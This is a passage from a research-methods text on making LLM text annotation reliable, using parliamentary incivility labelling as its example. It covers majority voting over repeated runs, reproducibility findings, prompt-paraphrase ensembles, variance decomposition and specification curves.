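The usual way to pool labels is a majority vote. Let $p$ be the probability that one run gives a speech its commoner label. If the runs are independent, three runs produce a majority for that label when all three give it or exactly two do:

$$V_3=p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

With $p$ = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. For five runs, the formula adds the cases with five, four and three matching labels:

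$$V_5=p^5+5p^4(1-p)+10p^3(1-p)^2$$

This gives 0.942. To see how stable the pooled label is, suppose a colleague repeats the whole vote. The two votes agree if both return the more common label or both return the other one, which happens with probability $V^2+(1-V)^2$. At $p$ = 0.8, two single runs agree 68 percent of the time, two votes of three runs each agree 81 percent of the time, and two votes of five runs each agree 89 percent of the time.

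| Chance of the commoner label in one run | Wins a vote of 3 | Wins a vote of 5 | Two single runs agree | Two votes of 3 agree | Two votes of 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 50.5% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 52.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 68.0% | 81.4% | 89.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 90.5% | 98.6% | 99.8% |

Voting helps least on the most ambiguous speeches. If the more common label appears in 55 percent of runs, it wins a majority vote of five runs only 59.3 percent of the time, and a vote of 21 runs 68 percent of the time. It would take about 270 runs to raise that to 95 percent.

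*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that as the number of runs grows, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy for that text therefore approaches 100 percent if the answer is right and 0 percent if it is wrong. If a single run labels a speech correctly 40 percent of the time, a vote of five has only a 32 percent chance of producing the correct label.

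Voting can raise average accuracy while making the answers to many individual questions worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for one model and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for the other, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of the problems for the first and 66 percent for the second. The averages rose because large gains on a few problems outweighed the many losses. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with gains on easy questions and losses on some of the hardest. On 37 questions that GPT-4.1-nano got right only about 13 percent of the time, voting lowered its accuracy by nine percentage points.

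These problems are harder than most labelling tasks, so the losses may be smaller for speeches. How much voting helps depends on how the errors are distributed across speeches. Suppose a model labels 80 percent of speeches correctly. If each speech has an 80 percent chance of a correct label on each run, a majority vote over five runs raises accuracy to 94 percent. If the model is always right on 80 percent of the speeches and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing.

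Two runs on speeches with gold labels can help to tell these cases apart. Both runs would be right on 64 percent of the speeches in the first case and 80 percent in the second. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of a vote of any size from the average chance of a correct answer and the average of the squared chance, which is the chance that two independent runs are both right. These bounds can also show when a model that is less accurate than another in a single run might be more accurate after voting.

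For one-word replies, the most common label across many runs at temperature 1 is usually the same as the label from a single run with greedy decoding. Voting is more useful when the model has no temperature setting or writes out its reasoning first. In the latter case, the vote covers several lines of reasoning instead of the single one that greedy decoding follows.

### Fifty runs of finance and accounting tasks

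The largest test of repeated runs in this literature comes from Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*. They gave three OpenAI models five types of task that are common in finance and accounting research:

- **Classification:** whether each of 10,000 sentences from companies' annual reports was forward-looking, and where each of 1,096 sentences from the US Federal Reserve's policy statements fell on a five-point scale from dovish (favouring lower interest rates) to hawkish (favouring higher ones).
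- **Sentiment:** whether sentences from news and annual reports, and paragraphs from companies' conference calls with investors, were positive, negative or neutral.
- **Summaries:** of 1,000 annual-report sections and 1,000 conference-call presentations.
- **Text generation:** answers to 2,000 questions that analysts had asked on those calls.
- **Prediction:** whether a company's earnings would rise or fall, and to what amount, for 1,000 cases.

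They ran each task 50 times between December 2024 and February 2025, at a temperature of 0 with a different seed each time, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. The seeds should have had no effect at that temperature, so the variation probably came mostly from the arithmetic on OpenAI's servers. A higher temperature would probably have produced more variation.

| Task | Model | Two runs agree, on average | Same label in all 50 runs | Krippendorff's alpha |
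|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking or not | GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 96.2% | 0.97 |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 98.1% | 92.2% | 0.93 |
| Federal Reserve, five labels | GPT-4o-mini | 88.9% | 55.7% | 0.86 |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.0% | 65.3% | 0.91 |
| Sentiment, four kinds of text | GPT-4o-mini | 97.8–98.7% | 88.3–95.1% | 0.96–0.98 |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 96.4–97.5% | 81.1–90.7% | 0.94–0.96 |
| Earnings up or down | GPT-4o | 99.2% | 94.9% | 0.98 |
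| | GPT-4o-mini | 99.3% | 97.3% | 0.99 |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 98.5% | 93.7% | 0.97 |

Agreement between runs was very high with two or three labels and clearly lower with five. GPT-3.5-turbo was more consistent than GPT-4o-mini on the Federal Reserve's statements, so the newer model was not always steadier. The models also varied more when they gave a number. Two forecasts of the same company's earnings differed by an average of 2.1 percent for GPT-4o, 6.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo.

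Summaries kept much the same meaning from run to run, but their length differed by about 8.5 percent. Wang and Wang used another program to classify each summary's tone. For annual reports, summaries from two runs had the same tone 84 percent of the time, and alpha was 0.68. For the conference calls, agreement was higher at 96 percent but alpha was slightly lower at 0.65, probably because nearly all of those summaries were positive.

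#### Pooling three to five runs

Wang and Wang tested voting on the Federal Reserve sentences on which the 50 runs had disagreed. They drew between 2 and 20 of the runs at random, took a majority vote, and repeated this to produce 50 pooled sets of labels. Without pooling, a sentence received its most frequent label in an average of about 86 percent of runs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 82 percent for GPT-4o-mini. With three to five runs per vote, these averages rose to 94 and 91 percent. With five runs per vote, all 50 pooled sets agreed on about 65 percent of these sentences for GPT-3.5-turbo and 55 percent for GPT-4o-mini. With 20 runs per vote, they agreed on about 85 and 78 percent.

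The results for 20 runs are probably too favourable. Two votes that each use 20 of the same 50 runs share about eight runs, so they agree more often than two votes based on entirely new runs would. The overlap is much smaller for votes of three or five runs.

Averaging also made the length of summaries more stable. The typical difference between two results fell from 8.5 percent with one run to about 3 percent with five and 1.5 percent with 20. Independent noise should shrink with the square root of the number of runs, to 3.8 and 1.9 percent.

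Pooling improved one model's accuracy and reduced the other's. Wang and Wang pooled runs on news sentences where at least 75 percent of the expert annotators had agreed on a label but the model's runs had not. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.84, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 0.29 to below 0.23. They suggest that newer models may combine repeated answers better. A simpler explanation is that voting picks the label a model gives most often, which on these sentences was usually right for GPT-4o-mini and usually wrong for GPT-3.5-turbo.

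#### Comparison with human annotators

Five to eight finance experts labeled each news sentence. GPT-4o-mini's runs agreed with one another more than the experts did on 52.5 percent of the sentences, less on 4.8 percent, and equally on the rest. Even where only 50 to 75 percent of the experts agreed, the models gave their own most frequent label in 97 to 98 percent of runs.

Wang and Wang conclude that the models are more consistent than human experts, but they compare one model answering 50 times with several people answering once each. A fairer test would have the same expert label the sentences again, or compare several experts with several models.

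The result also means that repeated runs can miss ambiguity that is obvious to people. Nakamura and colleagues found that different models disagreed much more often on texts that had also divided the human coders, and that repeated runs of a single model can give a similar signal, but one whose usefulness varies from model to model. So even if all ten runs agree on a speech, the political scientist should not assume that it is clear-cut.

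#### Effect on regressions

Wang and Wang also simulated how variation in the length of summaries would affect a regression. They treated one set of lengths as the truth, generated an outcome that depended on it, and repeated the regression with other sets. Across 10 million regressions, the conclusion about statistical significance was correct 97.35 percent of the time. Pooling three runs raised this to 98.49 percent. Significant effects almost never had the wrong sign.

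This is good evidence that random variation between runs did little harm in the case they simulated. Because the "true" lengths came from the model itself, the simulation leaves out errors that the model repeats in every run. The dispute about using such labels in regressions is mainly about those errors. The simulation also drew each document's length separately, so it would not capture a change that affected a whole run.

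### Choosing the number of runs

Recommendations differ partly because repeated runs serve two purposes. Wang and Wang suggest three to five runs to make results more stable. Camuffo and colleagues want to measure the variation itself, and they recommend 20 runs per prompt for single labels, with a minimum of 10. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera advise choosing the number according to the uncertainty observed.

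Ten runs are enough to find most of the closely contested speeches, but too few to estimate the label probabilities for any one speech precisely. Even if all ten runs agree, the other label could have a probability of up to 26 percent, using a 95 percent confidence limit. With 20 runs that all agree, the limit is 14 percent.

The pilot shows whether pooling is worth the extra runs. Suppose it suggests that 100 of the 1,000 speeches each have a 60 percent chance of getting their more common label and the rest are clear-cut. Two single runs will differ on about 48 speeches, two majority votes of five runs each on about 43, and two majority votes of 21 runs each on about 29. If the chance is 80 percent instead, the number falls from about 32 with single runs to about 11 with votes of five, so five runs are a good choice.

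In the 60 percent case, the time would be better spent clarifying the definition of incivility. When Nakamura and colleagues gave clearer rules for one task, alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed better with the humans.

With two labels, a researcher can take a five-run vote without running every speech five times. She can run each speech three times and stop if all three labels match, because two more runs could not change the outcome. If the labels differ, she runs that speech twice more. In the 60 percent case, about 72 speeches would need the extra runs, so the vote would take about 3,144 calls instead of 5,000 and return the same labels. She should compute agreement from the first three runs only, since the later ones cover only difficult speeches.

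### Fixing the pooling rule and reporting the spread

The researcher should write down the pooling rule before she sees how it affects the party coefficient. Otherwise she could try several rules, or several single runs, and keep the result she likes best. Wang and Wang call such selection among runs "G-hacking", after p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until one is statistically significant. They consider the risk low for most finance and accounting tasks because the runs agree so closely. The risk would be higher for a study with many borderline cases and a coefficient near the significance threshold.

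The rule has to cover more than the majority:

- **Ties.** An odd number of runs prevents ties between two labels, but not among three or more. For the five ordered labels from dovish to hawkish, Wang and Wang broke ties by taking the median.
- **Missing labels.** A refusal can turn five runs into four. The rule should state how many valid labels a speech needs and what happens if it has fewer.
- **Numbers.** Camuffo and colleagues recommend the median, or a mean that leaves out the most extreme values.
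- **Close calls.** They also recommend that two people review near-ties without seeing each other's decisions. For a vote of five, the researcher could define a near-tie as a split of three to two.

Camuffo and colleagues measure variation by drawing repeated answers at a temperature of about 1, decide on the pooling rule, and then take the final label from a single call at temperature 0. The repeated answers are good for finding borderline cases, but their spread does not describe the final labels, which should vary much less. A researcher who uses this method also needs a few complete runs at temperature 0.

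In the article, the political scientist should report the number of runs, exact agreement (the share of speeches that got the same label in every run), and alpha with a confidence interval. She can compute the interval with a bootstrap, which means drawing 1,000 speeches at random from her 1,000, allowing repeats, recomputing alpha, and doing this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of these alpha values form the interval.

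She should also report the party coefficient for each single run and for the pooled labels. The single-run coefficients will usually vary more than the pooled coefficient does. To measure the pooled coefficient's variation directly, she can run the task 15 times, divide the runs into three groups of five, and compare the three pooled coefficients.

### Keeping the whole distribution

A majority vote discards the size of the majority. A speech labeled civil in three of five runs gets the same final label as one labeled civil in all five. In a simulated survey, a vote would hide the variation in answers that the survey is meant to capture, because it returns one answer for everyone, just as temperature 0 does.

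Voting can also distort a comparison between groups, though less than greedy decoding does. In the earlier example, where 80 of the 100 close speeches belong to one party, the close speeches add 4.8 percentage points to the gap in incivility. A vote of five would label only about 32 percent of them uncivil, instead of 40 percent, and reduce their contribution to 3.8 points. A vote of 21 would reduce it to 2.1 points.

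She can avoid this by using the share of runs that said "uncivil" as the outcome in her regression. On average, the share preserves the full 4.8 points no matter how many runs she makes, and more runs only reduce the noise. As with token probabilities, she first has to check the shares against gold labels.

### Reading the distribution from one call

If the API returns token probabilities and the model replies with one word, the researcher can get the distribution without repeated runs. A label can begin with several different tokens, such as "Unc" or "unc", so she has to add them up. With $q(t)$ for the probability of token $t$ at the start of the reply, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a formula that, for this example, becomes

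$$P(\text{uncivil})=\frac{\sum_{t\in U}q(t)}{\sum_{t\in U}q(t)+\sum_{t\in C}q(t)}$$

where $U$ contains the tokens that begin "uncivil" and $C$ those that begin "civil". Suppose the probabilities are 0.42 for "Unc", 0.10 for "unc", 0.44 for "Civil" and 0.02 for "civil". The two labels have totals of 0.52 and 0.46, so the probability of "uncivil" is 0.52/0.98 = 0.53. Greedy decoding would nevertheless return "Civil", because that is the likeliest single token. To estimate the 0.53 to within five percentage points by sampling, she would need about 380 runs.

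An API may return only the 20 most likely tokens, so the totals can miss rare spellings. Averaging over a few calls reduces the small shifts from the server's arithmetic.

Some evidence suggests that using the whole distribution also improves accuracy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) had models judge the quality of other models' answers, and compared the likeliest judgement with the average of all possible judgements, weighted by their token probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the paper used the average to score or compare answers, models did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. This fits with written reasoning's tendency to push the final label's probability close to 0 or 1.

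The method can't be used with models that always reason before they answer. *SLMJury* (2026) notes that, with a limit of ten tokens, such models use them all up on reasoning before they reach a verdict. The political scientist has to sample complete replies instead and count the labels. Twenty runs per speech would estimate the probability for one close speech only to within about 21 percentage points, but the average over 100 close speeches to within about two.

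## Averaging over prompts that mean the same

Repeating a prompt does not remove the effect of its wording. If the political scientist's phrasing makes the estimated gap between the parties four percentage points larger than a typical phrasing would, the average over repeated runs will also be four points larger. To average out the effect of wording, she needs to pool the answers to a prompt ensemble, a set of prompts that mean the same but use different words.

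### The variance of an average over prompts and runs

Suppose she uses $m$ prompts, runs each one $k$ times on all 1,000 speeches, and averages the resulting estimates of the party gap. Let $\sigma_P$ be the standard deviation between prompts and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation between runs of the same prompt. If the effects of the wordings are independent of each other, and so is the noise in the runs, the variance of the average is

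$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{mk}$$

Extra runs of the same prompts reduce only the last term. For illustration, the table uses a limit of 20 complete runs and standard deviations of 4 points between prompts and 2 points between runs.

| Plan | Variance from prompts | Variance from runs | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 20 runs | 16.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 points |
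| 4 prompts, 5 runs each | 4.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 points |
| 10 prompts, 2 runs each | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 points |
| 20 prompts, 1 run each | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 point |

Even a million runs of one prompt would leave 4.0 points. Every row has the same total number of runs, so the variance from runs is the same in each. By this formula, spreading a fixed number of runs over more prompts therefore never increases the total variance.

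How much averaging over prompts helps depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) splits the variance in models' creative answers by source. For originality, prompts accounted for 36.4 percent of the variance and repeated sampling for 10.6 percent. For fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas, prompts accounted for 4.2 percent and repeated sampling for 33.7 percent. A researcher studying fluency therefore gains much less from rewording the prompt than one studying originality.

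If a researcher runs each prompt only once, she can't tell whether two results differ because of the wording or because of chance. Running each prompt twice lets her estimate both variances. If the two-run averages for ten prompts have a variance of 18, and runs of the same prompt have a variance of 4, then chance contributes half of that 4, or 2, to the variance of the averages. Subtracting 2 from 18 leaves 16, so the standard deviation between prompts is 4 points.

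Labelling more speeches doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording either. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge 4,676 pairs of chatbot replies, using five prompts each. He treated the average over all 15 combinations as the truth and computed ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals from each combination separately. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs only 78 percent of them contained the truth, because the extra data had narrowed each interval around the result for one model and prompt.

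Messing also compared ways to allocate a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls first for more questions and then, once there were no more questions, for more prompts.

Some effects of wording cancel out in a comparison between parties. If a prompt makes the model a little stricter with every speech, the rate of incivility rises for both parties and the gap may hardly change. The gap is more sensitive to wordings that change *which* speeches the model calls uncivil. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how to separate these effects with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variance in scores among its sources. In a simulated example, models rate 120 written requests by learners of English. The reliability of the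 ranking is 0.74 with one prompt and one run, 0.78 with five runs of that prompt, and 0.84 with one run of each of four prompts. These numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

### A fair sample of acceptable wordings

The formula assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of the wordings a competent researcher might have used. Twenty paraphrases that one model writes from one original may share many quirks. If these shared quirks account for half of the variance between prompts, averaging does not reduce that half. The total variance is then 8 + 8/20 + 0.2 = 8.6, and the standard deviation is 2.9 points instead of 1.0.

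Searching for the single best prompt does not avoid this problem. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) points out that the search finds only the best of a limited set, which the researcher chose by intuition. Near-identical paraphrases make the answers look more stable than they are, and paraphrases that alter the definition add variance unrelated to wording.

### Building and checking the ensemble

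The political scientist can build her ensemble in eight steps:

1. Fix the definition of incivility and decide which borderline cases it covers.
2. Write about 15 candidate prompts, or have several people and models write them independently.
3. Ask two experts whether each candidate requires the same judgement as the original, and drop any that doesn't.
4. Vary the order of the labels, the place of the definition and the layout on purpose, so that no single arrangement dominates.
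5. Freeze the set, with a date and a hash, before looking at any party gap.
6. Run every prompt on the same speeches, and count the unreadable replies for each prompt separately.
7. Pool the answers by a rule chosen in advance.
8. Publish every prompt with its own result.

Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases that have passed such a check. The hard part is deciding what counts as the same question.

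| Candidate wording | What changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A speech is uncivil if it insults or demeans a person or group. | Nothing (the original) | Keep |
| Reply "uncivil" if the speech insults or demeans a person or group, otherwise "civil". | Sentence structure and order of labels | Keep |
| You are coding parliamentary debates. Does the speaker insult or demean any person or group? | Role and question form | Keep |
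| A speech is uncivil if it is disrespectful. | The concept: ignoring a question can be disrespectful without being an insult | Drop |
| A speech is uncivil if it attacks a person or group. | The concept: harsh criticism of a minister's record now counts | Drop |

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) used a more thorough check. They had a model write four rewordings of each prompt, then asked three people to rate whether each pair of prompts called for the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100. They also had ten people do the task from the different wordings, and agreement among the ten was high. Their agreement is stronger evidence than the ratings, because people may consider two instructions equivalent and still apply them differently.

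Software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning cannot replace these checks. Subasic and colleagues' prompts had an average similarity score of 0.93 out of 1, but pairs with higher scores did not produce more similar judgements.

Kishore lists the reply format among the features to vary, while Messing wants it to stay the same in every prompt. A new format can produce replies that the parsing rule can't read, and these failures then look like an effect of wording. A researcher can safely vary the format if a pilot shows that her parsing rule reads the replies to all versions equally well.

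The pilot can also show whether wording matters more than run noise. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) comes with Python code that treats repeated runs of a prompt as different coders and computes Krippendorff's alpha among them. She can compute alpha again with the prompts as the coders, using one run of each. If this second alpha is much lower, she should use her remaining runs for new wordings.

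### How much rewording changes the answers

Subasic and colleagues use the term "prompt lottery" for judgements that depend on which of several equivalent prompts is used. They tested models that rate the quality of other texts, a task much like labelling speeches. Combining 12 datasets, several kinds of rating, five models and five wordings gave them 825 experimental conditions. They set the temperature close to 0 and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

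Five identical runs of the same prompt had a kappa of 0.89, while five wordings of it had an average kappa of about 0.40, which the paper elsewhere puts as low as 0.24. The human annotators who worked from different wordings reached 0.80. Agreement varied a good deal between questions.

| What the models judged | Possible answers | Kappa across five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer follows from the evidence | 1 to 5 | 0.69 |
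| Whether an answer is correct | 1 to 5 | 0.47 |
| Whether a reply in a conversation is interesting | Yes or no | 0.39 |
| Whether the reply is understandable | Yes or no | 0.31 |
| How good a reply is in general | 1 to 10 | 0.28 |
| Whether the reply is of good quality | Yes or no | 0.26 |

Incivility is probably closer to the lower rows, because experts can disagree about it. How run noise compares with the effect of wording also depends on the temperature. At 0.7, five identical runs had a kappa of only 0.39, about as low as the average for five wordings at a temperature near 0. A researcher whose model doesn't accept a low temperature may therefore get a lot of variation from both repeated runs and wording.

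As with repeated runs, the overall result can be much steadier than the individual labels. On three datasets, the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings differed by at most 0.02 between the default prompt and the best one. But when Subasic and colleagues used the ratings to rank four models, 43 percent of the rank positions changed between prompts on a test of factual answers, while none changed on one set of conversations. The political scientist should therefore compute her party gap for each prompt, as she does for each run.

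#### Pooling the answers

Subasic and colleagues compared several ways of pooling the five ratings. The table gives the correlation with human ratings on each of the three datasets.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single prompt | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Most common rating | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average rating | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rating shared by more than half of the prompts | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
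| The same, but using the average if there is no majority | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Averaging beat the best single prompt on all three datasets. Requiring a majority did even better, but it drops texts for which the prompts produce no majority label, and those are probably the hardest ones. When those texts were given the average instead, the majority method did worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. In a study of party differences, dropping such texts could remove more speeches from one party than the other. It is safer to keep all the speeches and use the share of prompts that produced the label "uncivil".

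Five prompts cost five times as much as one. To reduce the cost, Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether the first judgement would match the majority, and used the other prompts only when a match was unlikely. This cut the average from 5 calls to about 2, and they report that it recovered 86 percent of the decisions from full pooling. The small model needed about 370,000 training examples, far more than a single labelling study can supply. The earlier shortcut of stopping after three matching labels also works with five prompts and two labels, but she would then lack a complete result for every prompt.

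The experiment didn't compare five prompts with five runs of one prompt, so some of the improvement may come from asking five times rather than from varying the wording.

#### Paraphrases against repeated runs at the same cost

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for a different purpose, to test whether variation among a model's answers shows which answers are wrong. They asked GPT-3.5 to answer 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and divided a fixed number of answers per question among different numbers of paraphrases.

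Their measure is the AUROC, which here is the probability that the answers vary more for a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong than for one it gets right. A value of 50 percent is no better than chance.

| Answers per question | Paraphrases × answers to each | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 79.0% |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 82.9% |
| 6 | 3 × 2 | 84.3% |
| 6 | 6 × 1 | 84.9% |
| 12 | 1 × 12 | 83.5% |
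| 12 | 4 × 3 | 87.4% |
| 12 | 6 × 2 | 86.4% |

Six answers to six paraphrases were slightly more informative than twelve answers to a single prompt. Paraphrasing did not make the answers less accurate, whereas raising the temperature made them more informative but less accurate. On a second set of questions, the gain with six answers was smaller, from 66.8 to 69.6 percent.

For the speeches, this suggests that disagreement between prompts is a better warning of a wrong label than disagreement between runs. But the evidence comes from old models and factual questions, and the gain depended on the model's training. With twelve answers, six paraphrases raised the figure from 79.2 to 83.6 percent for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 87.5 to 88.1 percent for the base version, which was not trained as a chatbot.

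#### An analysis of 132,000 prompt variations

The largest of these experiments covers much more than paraphrases. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten variations of each of 12,000 instructions. One model answered all 132,000 prompts, and another scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score across their 11 versions also had a smaller spread of scores, and the relationship was strong ($R^2$ = 0.70).

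Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of it may be simple arithmetic. If ten versions score 90 and an eleventh scores 30, the average falls from 90 to 84.5 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 17. An instruction that averages near 100 also has little room to vary.

The variations also don't all preserve the meaning. Only two of the ten were ordinary paraphrases. Others added irrelevant stories, vague conditions or typing errors, which a careful researcher would leave out of an ensemble. The spread therefore can't serve as an estimate of $\sigma_P$ for a labelling study.

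In a more useful follow-up experiment, they rewrote prompts to include precise technical terms and explicit instructions. For code-writing tasks, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average score rose from 77 to 83. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the average score also fell, from 79 to 73. A labelling task is more like code-writing than creative writing because the researcher wants one consistent interpretation, so it makes sense to make the definition of incivility more precise before paraphrasing it.

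### When rigid scoring looks like prompt sensitivity

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the standard method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model read Gemma-2's full replies and judged whether they matched the correct answer, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

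Rankings became more stable too. The average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A simple program can sometimes score the replies instead of a model. On a mathematics test, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results.

Messing found the same problem with a single bad prompt. On MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompts, and wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the average score. A fifth prompt did not ask for the answer as a letter, so many replies reached the length limit. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70 percent.

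These results conflict less with those of Subasic and colleagues than they seem to. Hua and colleagues mostly used questions with one correct answer, which were also among the more stable questions in the prompt lottery. Even then, individual answers changed while the average accuracy stayed nearly constant. When people checked a sample of the replies, all 12 prompts led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on only 73 percent of the questions.

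The political scientist should therefore read some raw replies to each prompt before she attributes a difference to wording. If one prompt produces many unreadable replies, she should fix the parsing rule or replace the prompt before the full study.

### Showing the spread with a specification curve

A specification curve shows the result of every version of a study. The researcher lists the choices she could defend, runs the study with each combination, sorts the estimates from smallest to largest, and marks which choices produced each one. If there are too many combinations to run, she can run a random sample.

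Suppose the political scientist tries two positions for the definition, two orders for the labels and two reply formats, which gives eight versions of the prompt.

| Party gap | Definition | Label listed first | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | After the speech | Civil | JSON |
| 1.8 points | After the speech | Civil | One word |
| 2.1 points | After the speech | Uncivil | JSON |
| 2.9 points | After the speech | Uncivil | One word |
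| 5.8 points | Before the speech | Civil | JSON |
| 6.3 points | Before the speech | Civil | One word |
| 6.9 points | Before the speech | Uncivil | JSON |
| 7.4 points | Before the speech | Uncivil | One word |

The average gap is 4.3 points, but no version gives a result close to that. The estimates average 2.0 points when the definition follows the speech and 6.6 when it comes first. She can compare both arrangements with her gold labels to see which works better. The curve needs no extra calls, because she already has a result for every prompt in her ensemble.

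Crainic, Yee and Koh applied the method to simulated survey respondents in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They used three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. Their design had six models, 600 specifications and 2,592 cells. The choices included the model, the description of the respondent, the framing of the question and the temperature.

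The difference between the simulated parties had the same direction in 95 percent of specifications for two questions and 83 percent for the third. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16 percent of the variance and the choice of model for 6.5 percent. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. The size of the difference was much less accurate than its direction. On the well-posed questions, the simulated parties were 1.71 to 2.17 times as far apart as real voters.

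Estimates can also differ in direction. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 real participants in a psychology study under 252 configurations, which differed in model, temperature or reasoning effort, personal details and the presentation of the questions. The correlation between believing in a just world and preferring one racial group to another was 0.26 among the real participants, but ranged from −0.26 to 0.71 in the simulations.

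The average simulated correlation was 0.21, close to the human figure, but this is weak evidence that averaging corrects a simulation's errors in general. Configurations that did well on one measure often did badly on another. For instance, none of them ranked the participants well, as the correlation with their real scores never exceeded 0.36. Part of the spread is also chance, since a correlation of about 0.2 among 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1.

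*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar spread for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 configurations, the results ranged from anchoring in the wrong direction to effects larger than people typically show. Readers can learn much more from such a curve than from its average.

### When an average misleads

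An average over prompts has a clear meaning only if the prompts all measure the same thing. Suppose half of them define incivility as insulting people and the other half as breaking the rules of debate. One party might insult people more while the other interrupts more often. If the gap between the parties is 6 points under one definition and −2 under the other, the average of 2 points describes neither insults nor interruptions. The researcher should report two results, each averaged over paraphrases of one definition.

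The same distinction matters in simulated surveys. Real people often answer differently when a question about gun control mentions safety instead of rights. If a model does too, it may be simulating people correctly, and averaging over the two framings would hide that. But adding a blank line shouldn't change anybody's opinion, so a researcher can treat its effect as noise.

Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the prompts share. Kishore built such an error into his simulated data by having the models, but not the human raters, give longer texts higher scores. The average over four prompts and three models correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings and met the usual standards for agreement. Yet each standard deviation of extra length still raised the models' scores by 0.23 points on a six-point scale, relative to the human ratings. He found the error by regressing the difference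 between the model and human scores on text length. The political scientist can run the same check on her gold-labelled speeches. This is especially important if one party tends to give longer speeches.

### A single standard prompt script

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that researchers reduce the variation at its source by filling in the same prompt template, which fixes the order and kinds of content but leaves the details to the researcher.

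| Part of the script | What it could contain for the speeches |
|---|---|
| Role (optional) | A research assistant who codes parliamentary debates |
| Task | The source of the speeches, the two labels and the concept |
| Definition of each label | Uncivil means insulting or demeaning a person or group |
| Positive indicators | Name-calling, mockery of a person |
| Negative indicators | Strong criticism of a policy, without insults |
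| Borderline cases (optional) | If the speaker criticises a person's decision, ask whether the words also demean the person |
| Output format | JSON with a label and a high, medium or low level of confidence |
| Examples (optional) | Five to ten labelled speeches for each label |
| Earlier labels (optional) | Speeches that the model has already labelled, with their labels |

The indicators make the boundary between the labels explicit, and the fixed output format prevents many unreadable replies. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera find that the role has little effect, but they include it in the template in case future models respond to it differently. A shared template also makes it easier for colleagues to see which parts they could change in a robustness test.

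They suggest that including earlier labels reduces the influence of any single phrase in the prompt. But this makes each label depend on the ones before it, so an early mistake can affect the labels of later speeches. The researcher also has to record and vary the order of the speeches.

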